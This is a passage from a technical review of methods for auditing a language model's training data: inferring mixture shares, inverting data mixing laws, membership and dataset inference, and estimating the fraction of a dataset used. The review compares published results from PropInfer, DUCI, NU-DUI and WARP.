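For each base model, Huang and colleagues trained 35 to 42 reference models on data in which 20% to 80% of the patients were female. They generated about 100,000 texts from each of three prompts and counted the fraction that contained each word. One algorithm selected the most informative words, and another learned to predict the share of female patients from those words' frequencies. For comparison, they tried the same approach with perplexity in place of word frequencies, measuring how well each model predicted conversations with male and with female patients. They also tried a method without reference models, in which GPT-4o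 labelled the patient's gender in 2,000 generated texts per prompt.

The table gives the average error over the three shares, in percentage points. Always answering 50% would give an error of 13.3.

| Base model | Finetuning | Word frequencies | Perplexity | Labelled text, no reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Chat completion | 3.3 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| Pythia | Chat completion | 4.4 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
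| Llama 3 | Chat completion | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 1 | Question and answer | 8.5 | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| Pythia | Question and answer | 13.1 | 19.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 | Question and answer | 8.8 | 19.1 | 14.5 |

In chat-completion mode, counting labels in the generated text was simpler and more accurate than training dozens of reference models. Reference models were useful in question-and-answer mode, where pretraining has more influence on the patients a model invents. Before finetuning, 63% to 68% of the patients in the models' texts were female, and the label counts were least accurate when the true share was 30%. The reference models had the same bias, so the fitted relation could partly correct for it. Even so, the word-frequency method was barely more accurate than a constant answer on Pythia. Asking the Llama models for the percentage gave errors of 13 to 16 points.

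In question-and-answer mode, the correction depended on knowing the base model. When Huang and colleagues used reference models built on Llama 3 to examine a finetuned Llama 1, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20 for true shares of both 30% and 70%, which is no better than always answering 50%. In chat-completion mode, not knowing the base model made little difference.

They did not use reference models for a second task, estimating the shares of patients with mental disorders, digestive disorders and concerns about childbirth. The method needs spare data that differs from the target's data only in the shares, and they considered this hard to arrange for several properties at once. A pretraining mixture poses the same difficulty, usually with more categories.

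In a follow-up, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested smaller shares. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 7B on medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% involved a particular formula for kidney function. The average error with reference models was about 0.9 percentage points in both modes, compared with 1.3 for always answering 5%. They also found that later post-training can shift the estimates.

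### Working back from losses

Developers train small models on known mixtures too, but they do it to choose a recipe. A data mixing law is a formula, fitted to such models, that predicts the loss on each source from the mixture. Jiasheng Ye and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2024. With kⱼ as the share of source j, the loss on source i is approximately

Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ exp(tᵢ₁k₁ + tᵢ₂k₂ + … + tᵢₙkₙ).

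The loss approaches a floor of cᵢ, and bᵢ sets how far above that floor it can be. Each tᵢⱼ describes how training on source j affects the loss on source i, and is negative if the training lowers that loss.

An auditor who knows the constants can work backwards. The auditor measures the target's loss on text from each source, subtracts cᵢ, divides by bᵢ and takes the logarithm:

tᵢ₁k₁ + tᵢ₂k₂ + … + tᵢₙkₙ = log[(Lᵢ − cᵢ) / bᵢ].

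Each source has one such equation, and only the shares are unknown. If T is the matrix of t values and β is the list of numbers on the right-hand sides, the shares are k = T⁻¹β.

For example, suppose there are two sources, web text and code, with these invented laws:

- Web loss = 2.0 + exp(−1.0 × web share − 0.2 × code share)
- Code loss = 0.8 + 1.2 exp(−0.4 × web share − 2.0 × code share)

A model trained on 80% web text and 20% code has losses of 2.432 and 1.384, and solving the two equations recovers 80% and 20%.

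Now suppose the target is larger than the models used to fit the laws, and its losses are 0.1 lower on both sources. The same calculation gives 105% web text and 24% code, because under the fitted laws a lower loss on a source implies a larger share of it in the training data. Scaling these to sum to 100% gives 81% and 19%, which is close to the truth. But if the larger model's loss is 0.1 lower only on code, the scaled estimates are 72% and 28%. The auditor therefore needs constants that are right for the target's size, architecture and amount of training data.

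The losses also depend on the text used to measure them. If the developer's code is cleaner than the auditor's, or the auditor's samples were in the training data, the losses will differ for reasons unrelated to the shares. Losses per token depend on the tokenizer too.

Like a classifier's confusion matrix, T must also be invertible. C4 and the rest of Common Crawl would probably have almost the same effect on every loss, so the auditor could estimate their combined share but not the share of each.

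Because the shares add up to one, the training runs cannot determine a unique matrix. Adding the same number to every t in a row and rescaling bᵢ to match leaves the law's predictions unchanged. It is safer to look for the shares that add up to one and best fit the losses. These shares are unique as long as any change to the mixture would change at least one predicted loss.

### Whether mixing laws hold at larger scales

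Recent work gives little reason to expect constants from small models to fit large ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that Ye and colleagues' law relates loss to the mixture alone, and needs an extra dimension to extrapolate to larger models. It proposes a law that includes model size. Models with up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active at a time) scored better on benchmarks when trained on mixtures chosen with this law than on mixtures chosen by other methods. An auditor could put the target's size into such a law, but developers of closed models often don't disclose it.

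*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several laws by training a model on the mixture each one chooses. In all four settings, a new law led to better predictions than the law by Ye and colleagues and three others. The constants can also be wrong even when the scale stays the same. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for choosing mixtures set the constants in their mixing laws inaccurately.

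Choosing a good mixture is an easier test than recovering an unknown one. Near the best mixture, small changes to the shares barely affect the average loss, so a developer can do well with a law that is somewhat wrong. An auditor has to explain the loss on each source, so the same inaccuracies cause errors in the estimated shares. The PropInfer results are also discouraging, since perplexity was a poor guide to the shares even with reference models of the right size and type.

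### Data Proportion Detection

*Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes inverting the mixing law without measuring any losses. The method generates text from the model, classifies it by source, and converts each source's share of that text into a loss. It then solves for the training shares as above.

The conversion relies on their first proposition, under which the probability that generated text belongs to a source equals the exponential of the negative expected loss on that source. Its proof contains two errors.

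First, it treats the average probability of a sentence from the source as the probability of the whole source. Suppose 40% of a model's output is code, spread evenly over a million possible programs. Each program has a probability of 0.4 in a million, so the average is also 0.4 in a million. The share of code is the sum of these probabilities, 0.4.

Second, the proof replaces the average of an exponential with the exponential of an average. If two sentences have losses of 1 and 3, the average of exp(−1) and exp(−3) is 0.209, but the exponential of minus the average loss is exp(−2), or 0.135.

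The proposition still fails if we use the average loss per token. The exponential of minus this loss is one divided by the perplexity. *Chameleon* (2025), a paper on choosing mixtures, reports perplexities of 4.20 on code and 40.11 on Common Crawl for one model. By the proposition, that model would write code almost ten times as often as web text, only because code is easier to predict.

The error can make the rest of the calculation impossible. If web text makes up 80% of the output, the proposition gives a loss of −log 0.8, or 0.22. With the floor of 2.0 from the earlier example, the next step would require the logarithm of a negative number, as it would for any source that supplies more than 13.5% of the output.

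Liang and colleagues tested whether counting generated text could recover the pretraining mixture of MAP-NEO 7B, an open model whose mixture is documented. They did not test the inversion, because nobody had fitted the constants for this model. They generated 100,000 texts, starting each from the beginning-of-text token, and classified them with a finetuned Llama 3 8B that was over 90% accurate. They used each category's share of these texts as the estimate of its share of the mixture, without correcting for the classifier's errors. The estimates were accurate for Common Crawl and code, which were large parts of the mixture, but not for the other categories. Liang and colleagues attribute the inaccurate estimates to messy generated text and an unreliable classifier.

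An auditor with access to token probabilities could still use a mixing law despite the flawed proposition, because they can measure the losses directly. But a 2026 survey of data mixing by Chen and colleagues still lists "inverse data mixing" as a direction for future research.

### What the reference models cost

Training reference models is practical for small finetunes. In PropInfer, each run on 6,500 conversations took 1.5 to 3 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), so training the 35 to 42 reference models for one base model took roughly 100 to 250 GPU-hours. Generating 100,000 texts took another two to five hours per model on one GPU. With three prompts, generation can take more GPU time than training. Finetuning on 50,000 conversations took 8 to 10 hours per run, which is still manageable. The auditor can also start from the same base model as the developer, if it is public and the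 auditor knows which one it is.

For pretraining, the auditor would have to train each reference model from scratch. Training 35 full-size models on as much data as the target would take 35 times the compute of the developer's pretraining run. Even 35 models might be too few, because PropInfer varied only one share. Trying every mixture of six sources in steps of ten percentage points would take 3,003 models.

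Assuming a formula reduces the number of mixtures needed. With six sources, the mixing law has eight constants for each loss, one of them redundant, so an auditor could in principle fit it with seven well-chosen mixtures. In practice, researchers use more. *Chameleon* estimates that fitting the law by Ye and colleagues takes 20 mixtures at each of four model sizes, which requires about a hundred times as much compute as its own method, which trains one small model.

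Small models keep such experiments affordable, but Chen and colleagues warn that these models only approximate the main model's behaviour and inevitably introduce bias. The amount of training data may also matter. In experiments on simulated data, *Distribution inference risks* (2022) found that larger training sets made this kind of inference harder, although the models it tested were much simpler than language models.

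Published models could serve as free reference models, but there are few of them, and their recipes do not vary usefully. The overall mixtures of the five Olmicro models, for example, differ only because the larger models had more pretraining, so an auditor could not separate the effect of the mixture from the effects of model size and amount of training.

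## Measuring how much of a given dataset was used

An auditor who holds a particular dataset, such as a newspaper's archive, can ask what fraction of it the developer used. To convert that fraction into the dataset's share of all the training data, the auditor needs the size of the dataset, the number of times the developer repeated it and the total amount of training:

training share = fraction used × tokens in the dataset × average number of passes ÷ total training tokens.

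For example, Olmo 3's developers used two thirds of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and this made up 0.04% of the training mix. An auditor who wrongly concluded that they had used all of it would estimate 0.06%, which is far closer to the true share than LLMSurgeon's estimate from generated text. A rough estimate of how much of a small source was used can therefore give a good estimate of its share of the training data, as long as the auditor knows the other figures. Most developers disclose the total amount of data, but the number of passes over one dataset is harder to find out.

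The methods below detect the text itself, so they also count articles that reached the model only through a web crawl.

### Membership scores

Most of these methods start from membership inference on single items. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes an early version, in which a second model learns to distinguish the target model's behaviour on its training records from its behaviour on other records. For language models, most tests (usually called attacks) compute a score for each item and flag it as a member if the score passes a threshold.

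The simplest score is the loss. A low loss on a passage suggests that the model has seen it before, but simple, predictable text also has a low loss. Other scores try to correct for this:

- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the passage after an ordinary compression program has shrunk it. Repetitive text compresses well, so it no longer looks like a member just because it is easy to predict.
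- Min-K% averages the loss over only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Easy tokens have no effect on it.
- Neighbourhood scores compare the loss on the passage with the loss on slightly altered copies.
- Reference scores subtract the loss of another model, preferably one that has not seen the passage.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more powerful attack called LiRA. The auditor trains many reference models, some with the item and some without, and checks whether the target model's loss on the item better fits the losses of the models trained with it or those trained without it.

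Researchers usually summarise an attack's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Carlini and colleagues argue that average measures such as AUC don't show whether an attack can identify any members with confidence. They recommend reporting how many members an attack catches when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members.

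### Why the scores are weak on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using passages from the Pile's training data as members and passages from its test set as non-members. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code.

One reason is that developers train on a huge amount of text and usually make only about one pass over it, so a single passage has little effect on the model. When Duan and colleagues separately tested models trained for several passes, the attacks became more accurate as the number of passes increased.

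Another reason is that non-members share a lot of text with members. The table shows the percentage of seven-word sequences in the non-members that also appear in the Pile's training data. It then gives the best AUC of the five attacks on the largest model, first with ordinary non-members and then with only those with at most 20% overlap.

| Source | Average overlap | AUC, ordinary non-members | AUC, low-overlap non-members |
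|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| arXiv papers | 39.3% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| PubMed Central papers | 41.0% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| GitHub code | 76.9% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Web pages | – | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The scores in the last column are higher only because the remaining non-members are unlike the training data. An auditor who picked such non-members by accident would think the attack worked much better than it does.

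Differences in date can make a membership test seem more accurate than it is. Several earlier studies used text from before a model's cutoff date as members and newer text as non-members. When Duan and colleagues replaced the non-members from Wikipedia with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The new articles mention new events and use new terms, which the model predicts badly whether or not it has seen other articles from the same source.

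Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by changing a popular benchmark that compares old and new Wikipedia articles. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on the original benchmark. The AUC was still 0.7 after they replaced the old articles with ones from the Pile's validation set, even though the model had trained on neither set of articles in the new comparison.

Small differences in the text can also cause attacks to miss members. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in real members with others of similar meaning. The loss and reference attacks flagged only 2% to 8% of these altered members, at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. The attacks might similarly miss text that a developer had used if the developer had cleaned or formatted the dataset differently from the auditor's copy.

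### Stronger attacks

These attacks did not involve training reference models, so they may have failed because they were too simple. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining more than 4,000 small models on parts of C4. It ran LiRA with 128 reference models per target, and doubling that number barely improved the result. Each target made one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

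| Parameters in the target (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beats guessing, but not by much, and its performance shows no steady trend with model size. Repeating the training data made a larger difference. LiRA's AUC on a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

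Today's models may be harder to attack, because developers train them on far more text for their size. The Olmicro models, for example, were pretrained on over 1,500 tokens per parameter. Duan and colleagues found that the accuracy of attacks on Pythia peaked early in training and then generally fell.

The newest benchmark, *OLMo-Detect*, compares 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models across pretraining, midtraining and post-training. It matches members and non-members closely and checks the non-members against the training data. The best AUC is 0.68. Curated mathematical text is much easier to detect than anything else, and the main patterns also hold for OLMo 3 and other developers' models. An auditor who used the same attack on a mathematics dataset and a news archive could therefore flag a larger share of the mathematics even if the developer had used the same fraction of each.

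Finetuning data is easier to identify if the base model is public. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the finetuned model with its base model at the tokens the finetuned model predicts wrongly. Finetuning on a passage raises the probability of the correct token even where another token remains more likely.

### Combining many weak scores

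A membership inference attack that barely beats guessing on one item can still be useful when its results are combined over thousands. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed testing a whole dataset at once. In experiments on image classifiers, the method could detect with over 99% confidence that someone had copied a model or its training data, using as few as 50 samples from the private dataset. The paper also showed, for a simple linear model, that membership inference weakens as the training set grows but dataset inference does not.

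Combining scores from many items can reveal a small difference between members and non-members. Suppose a random member outscores a random non-member 52% of the time, and the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width. The group averages are then 0.07 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 items from each group, the auditor would typically get a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 6% of the time by chance if the groups did not differ. With 10,000 from each, the p-value would be about three in ten million.

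Maini and colleagues adapted the method to language models. It needs a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set from the same distribution, which the developer cannot have seen. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split both sets in two.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every item, including several variants of each kind described above.
3. Use the first part of each set to fit a linear model that combines the scores, so as to distinguish suspect items from held-out ones.
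4. Apply the linear model to the second part of each set, and test whether the suspect items look more like members on average.

The third step is necessary because no single score worked on all 20 sources in the Pile. The linear model relied on comparisons with altered copies for Common Crawl pages and on perplexity for another collection of web text.

With 1,000 items from each set, the test detected all 20 sources in the training data of the largest Pythia model, with p-values below 0.1. Many of the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰, and about 100 items were enough to detect more than half the sources. When Maini and colleagues compared two halves of the validation data, which the model had not trained on, the test gave no false positives.

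A threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it looks because each test was repeated with ten random splits and the p-values were combined with a formula that roughly adds them when they are small. Their average therefore has to be about 0.01 or lower to pass. However, 20 tests without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that membership inference works on language models only when the auditor tests many documents together. Both methods rely on token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's text responses. It reports high accuracy on datasets of various sizes and formats.

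In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside the model, studying classifiers built on a language model with 14 million parameters. They measured how closely the model's internal representation of each keyword lined up with each class, such as "angry" or "sad". They then trained a reference model on the suspect dataset alone and checked whether its keywords lined up with the classes in a similar pattern to the target model's.

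On four emotion datasets, this method detected whether the target had trained on a given dataset with an AUC of 0.98. It also did much better than the alternatives on medical text, but Gobeajă and colleagues had created those datasets by dividing one collection by topic, which gave each a distinctive vocabulary. On English text by writers with different native languages, it did about 3% worse than the best alternative. The researchers warn that a dataset may also score highly if it closely resembles one the developer used. The method would need changes to work on pretraining data, because an ordinary language model has no fixed set of classes.

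### The dispute over false positives

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference attacks lack a sound estimate of their false-positive rate. Suppose a publisher finds that a model has an unusually low loss on one of its articles. To learn how often a model would have such a low loss without training on the article, the publisher would need models trained in the same way on the same data except for that article. Outsiders do not have the data, and training the models would cost too much even if they did.

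Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate from other text, and Zhang, Das and colleagues object to each approach. Articles published after the cutoff differ from older ones, as the Wikipedia experiments showed. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but helps only owners whose material dates from that period. A developer may also have collected that source well before the cutoff, or have added newer data without changing the official date.

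Maini and colleagues suggested that authors could use unpublished drafts as the held-out set. Zhang, Das and colleagues reply that a final version differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so a model might predict it better without having seen it. Publication also leads other people to write about the book online. They imagine J. K. Rowling picking the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" more readily than "Leo Osborne", because it would have seen reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about them.

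Testing more text does not remove differences between the drafts and the final versions. If the final versions are slightly easier to predict, a large enough sample will give a tiny p-value even when the developer used none of them.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble members. The false-positive rate could therefore be highest among unused items from the same collection as used ones, where an auditor most needs it to be low.

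Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular data. An owner can choose a string at random from, say, 1,000 candidates and hide it in a web page before publication. Later, the owner ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss on them. If the developer did not use the page, the hidden string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. This is true however the developer trained the model, provided that the string has not affected any other training text. They also accept statistical watermarks in the text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

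Several researchers propose marking data before release. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024) notes that ordinary membership inference gives no guarantee about how often it produces false detections. *Data Taggants* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier ownership tests and describes a way to alter a dataset so that its owner can later recognise models trained on it. However, marking cannot help with text that is already public.

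For unmarked data, later work has looked for better substitutes for the missing models. An auditor can train reference models without some of the data and measure the false-positive rate, but that rate applies only to models like the ones the auditor trained. An auditor can also generate artificial non-members. Neither option fully answers the objection, because an outsider cannot check that the reference models behave like the real model or that the artificial text behaves like the real text.

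### From flagged items to a fraction used

Yes-or-no tests also measure partial use poorly. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, tried two such methods on models trained on part of a dataset. Both missed small amounts of use, and they could return a "yes" when the developer had used 50% of the data but a "no" at 60%.

Counting the flagged items is no better unless the auditor corrects for errors. Let p be the fraction used. The attack flags members at its true-positive rate (TPR) and non-members at its false-positive rate (FPR), so

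fraction flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Solving for p gives the estimate that Tong, Ye and colleagues call DUCI:

p = (fraction flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a membership inference attack flags 55% of the items that were used in training and 50% of those that weren't. If the developer used 20% of the dataset, the attack flags 51% of all the items, which would be a very misleading estimate of the share used. Subtracting the 50% false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives 0.01/0.05, or 20%. LLMSurgeon applies the same correction to a classifier, but here there are only two categories, used and unused.

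However, dividing by 0.05 makes every error 20 times larger. With 1,000 items, the fraction flagged has a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate's standard error is about 0.32, which makes it almost useless. With 100,000 items, the estimate's standard error falls to about 0.03. A better attack helps more than extra data. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68, the best in *OLMo-Detect*, corresponds to rates of about 0.63 and 0.37. With 1,000 items, the estimate's standard error would then be about 0.06.

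Extra data cannot correct a mistake in the rates. If the true FPR is 0.51 and the auditor believes it is 0.50, an unused dataset will appear to be 20% used. The dispute over false positives therefore matters at least as much for measuring usage as for detecting it.

Tong, Ye and colleagues measure the rates by training one or more reference models on random halves of the dataset and counting how often the attack flags items inside and outside each half. They tested the method on image classifiers, using datasets of 500 images within training sets of 25,000. For each of six combinations of model and image collection, they averaged the error at each of 21 levels of use and reported the largest average. The table shows the range of these figures across the six combinations.

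| Reference models | DUCI, worst error in percentage points | Counting flagged items, worst error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–18 | 9–48 |
| 8 | 2–11 | 8–39 |
| 42 | 1–7 | 4–29 |

They report that the maximum error was below 10 points even with one reference model, but this is true of only five of the six combinations. Their 95% confidence intervals were about 10 points wide and contained the true value more than 90% of the time.

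These tests mostly assumed that the developer picks items at random, but developers usually select data for quality. When Tong, Ye and colleagues favoured either the most or the least informative images, DUCI's worst error rose from 6 to 11 points. A method that compares the target model with reference models at every possible level of use was slightly more accurate than DUCI under random selection, but its error rose from 5 points to more than 60 when selection was not random. To limit the error from non-random selection, DUCI can correct separately within groups of items that are about equally easy to detect.

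### DUCI on books

Tong, Ye and colleagues also finetuned GPT-2 on parts of books published in 2023, which it could not have seen in pretraining. They used the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of some books, all of others and none of the rest. Two reference models had each trained on a different half of every book. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Fraction of the book used | DUCI | Counting flagged sentences |
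|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 33.5 |
| 20% | 15.7 | 24.0 |
| 40% | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 12.9 |
| 100% | 5.7 | 24.5 |

The average error over all six rows is 9 points for DUCI and 19 for counting, compared with 30 for always answering 50%. But DUCI does worst where a copyright owner would most need accuracy, since it can't reliably distinguish an unused book from one the developer used a fifth of. Selecting text in order probably contributes to the error, because the formula's guarantee assumes independent choices.

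Tong, Ye and colleagues attribute the larger variation on text to the smaller gap between the two rates. Their variance formula has p(1 − p) in the numerator, so it gives zero variance for an unused book. That is correct only for a perfect attack. Otherwise, false positives vary by chance even when there are no members, so estimates for an unused book can still differ quite a lot.

These conditions were also much easier than those of pretraining. The targets were finetuned for three passes over a small amount of text, and the auditor knew the base model and the training method. Each model took about 20 minutes to finetune on one GPU.

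### Doing without reference models

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) proposes NU-DUI, a method that needs no reference models. It treats the membership scores of the suspect set as a mixture of scores from members and non-members. If the auditor has a sample of non-members, they can use mixture proportion estimation to estimate the share of non-members in the suspect set, and the rest is the fraction used.

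The auditor creates the non-members by having an image generator produce a variation of each suspect image. This generator must work differently from the target. Otherwise the variations would be the kind of image that the target already predicts well, and they would look like members. Łapacz and colleagues use a diffusion model, which forms a picture by removing noise, to test autoregressive models, which predict a picture piece by piece. To test diffusion models, they use an autoregressive generator.

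Generated images also contain faint traces that real ones do not. The method therefore passes every suspect image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, so that both sets contain the same traces. It then computes several membership scores for each image and applies an ordinary estimator, such as AlphaMax or TIcE.

Łapacz and colleagues tested five image generators with 1,000 suspect images at a time. They compared the full method with two alternatives, one that used real non-members and one that used artificial non-members but left the suspect images unaltered. The ranges show the average errors of four estimators, in percentage points.

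| Target | Real non-members | Artificial non-members | Artificial non-members and autoencoded suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 4.5–11.0 | 8.3–10.4 | 8.1–10.8 |
| RAR-XXL | 4.1–8.6 | 6.1–8.3 | 5.8–8.3 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0–17.4 | 10.3–13.2 | 11.2–12.6 |
| VAR-30 | 3.6–9.7 | 5.9–9.7 | 9.7–10.1 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 6.5–9.5 | 13.0–24.9 | 21.9–27.9 |

The full method works fairly well on the four autoregressive models, with its lowest error, 5.8 points, on RAR-XXL. On the diffusion model, it is about as inaccurate as always answering 50%, which would give an error of around 25 points if the true fractions were evenly spread. The scores don't cause this error, because the same estimators did well on this model with real non-members.

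Across the five models and four estimators that Łapacz and colleagues tested, autoencoding the suspect images increased the average error in 15 of 20 cases and reduced it in only four. These averages do not support their claim that autoencoding largely corrects the bias from artificial non-members.

NU-DUI's main advantage is its speed. An audit of RAR-XXL takes about 42.5 minutes on one GPU, while DUCI would need more than 1,500 GPU-hours to train a single reference model. However, the tests left out datasets the developer had not used at all, on the grounds that dataset inference already handles them. It would be worth testing NU-DUI on such datasets, because with artificial non-members and unaltered suspect images it overestimated usage when the true fraction was small.

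Łapacz and colleagues did not test language models, which would probably be more difficult. Nearly all language models learn by predicting the next token, so an auditor would have trouble finding a text generator that works differently from the target.

Second, mixture proportion estimation needs a range of scores in which members are rare compared with non-members. Suppose again that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that members outscore non-members 52% of the time (an AUC of 0.52). Members become half as common as non-members, relative to the size of each group, only at almost ten standard deviations below the non-members' average, and no realistic dataset has items that far out. With an AUC of 0.68, that point is less than one standard deviation below the average, so the method might work on the kinds of text that are easiest to detect.

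## Estimating what a model was finetuned on

Finetuning uses far less text than pretraining, but it comes last and strongly affects how a model writes. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts about 1.3 billion tokens in the example answers on which Ai2 finetuned OLMo 2, well under a thousandth of the pretraining data. A model can easily memorise a dataset of this size. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about 2 terabytes, while the finetuning data is often less than 1 gigabyte.

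The auditor often has the public base model as well as the finetuned one. Any difference between their weights must come from post-training, so the auditor does not have to separate the effects of finetuning from those of pretraining. Here the auditor estimates shares of the model's finetuning data, not of all its training data. PropInfer estimated these shares from word frequencies, but comparing the weights is more direct.

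### WARP: shares from the change in weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) describes the first method for recovering a finetuned model's data mixture from its released weights. The auditor needs the weights before and after finetuning, a list of the sources, and labelled examples from each source, called probes. The method has three steps.

1. **Interpolate.** Developers rarely release the copies they save during finetuning, so the auditor makes substitutes by blending the two sets of weights. Each blend is (1 − a) × base weights + a × finetuned weights, for 15 evenly spaced values of a between 0 and 1.
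2. **Project the gradients.** At each blend, the auditor computes the gradient for every probe. The negative gradient, −g, is the direction in which the weights would have to move to reduce the loss on that probe fastest. If v is the direction from the blend to the finetuned weights, the probe's score is (−g · v)/|v|, which is high if training on the probe would have pushed the model the way it actually went. The auditor rescales the scores at each blend to run from 0 to 1, then averages them within each source.
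3. **Convert the scores into shares.** The auditor either applies a fixed formula called softmax or trains a small neural network to do the conversion.

A simplified case shows why the scores carry information about the shares. Suppose finetuning consists of one small step on two sources with shares k₁ and k₂ and average gradients g₁ and g₂. The weights then move in the direction −(k₁g₁ + k₂g₂), and the score for source 1 is proportional to

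k₁(g₁ · g₁) + k₂(g₁ · g₂).

If the two gradients are equally long and at right angles, the second term is zero and the scores are in the same ratio as the shares. If the sources are similar, the scores are closer together. For example, with shares of 80% and 20%, and g₁ · g₂ half of g₁ · g₁, the scores are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, which looks like a 60/40 mixture. A classifier that confuses two sources has the same problem.

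Softmax does not correct for such overlap. It sets each source's share in proportion to exp(s/τ), where s is the source's average score and τ is a setting called the temperature. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give shares of 69% and 31% if τ is 0.25, but 88% and 12% if τ is 0.1. The neural network can learn a better conversion, but it needs reference models to train on.

### How accurate WARP was

Huang, Goyal and colleagues tested WARP on four datasets and treated each class as a source. SNLI has three classes of sentence pairs, AG News has news on four topics, Yelp has reviews rated from one to five stars, and Yahoo has questions on ten topics. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures and finetuned BERT and the smallest GPT-2 each on 5,000 examples from every mixture. They trained the network on 32 of the 40 finetuned models and tested it on the other eight, rotating the groups until they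 had tested it on all 40.

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for the version with linear blending and a neural network. The membership counts come from a simpler method, which counts the probes from each class whose loss dropped enough after finetuning.

| Dataset | WARP, BERT | Membership counts, BERT | WARP, GPT-2 | Membership counts, GPT-2 | Guess: equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
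| SNLI | 9.2 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| AG News | 3.1 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Yelp | 2.2 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Yahoo | 4.2 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Average | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 15.4 |

TIES, a more elaborate way of blending the weights, lowered the average for BERT slightly, to 4.6 points. The best averages, 4.6 for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, are about a quarter lower than those for membership counts. (The paper's text gives reductions of 35% and 30%, which do not match its table.) But membership counts were more accurate in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

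The comparison also gives WARP an advantage, because its network was trained on 32 models with known mixtures, while the membership counts had no similar correction. The softmax version, which needs no reference models, had an average error of 8.6 points on BERT, worse than membership counts, and 12.7 points on GPT-2, slightly better than membership counts.

On Yahoo, which has ten classes, the 6.4-point error for GPT-2 corresponds to an overlap accuracy of 68%. Guessing equal shares for all classes gives about 65.5%.

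Using real copies saved during finetuning worked less well than blending, with average errors of 7.4 points on BERT and 12.1 on GPT-2. Huang, Goyal and colleagues think the real path is noisier and so harder for the network to learn from. They also varied the length of finetuning for GPT-2 on AG News. With the network, the error was 13.0 points after 9 passes over the data, 14.7 after 12 and 12.4 after 18. With softmax, the error rose from 17.5 to 19.3, and in the two longer runs it was higher than the 17.9 from guessing equal shares.

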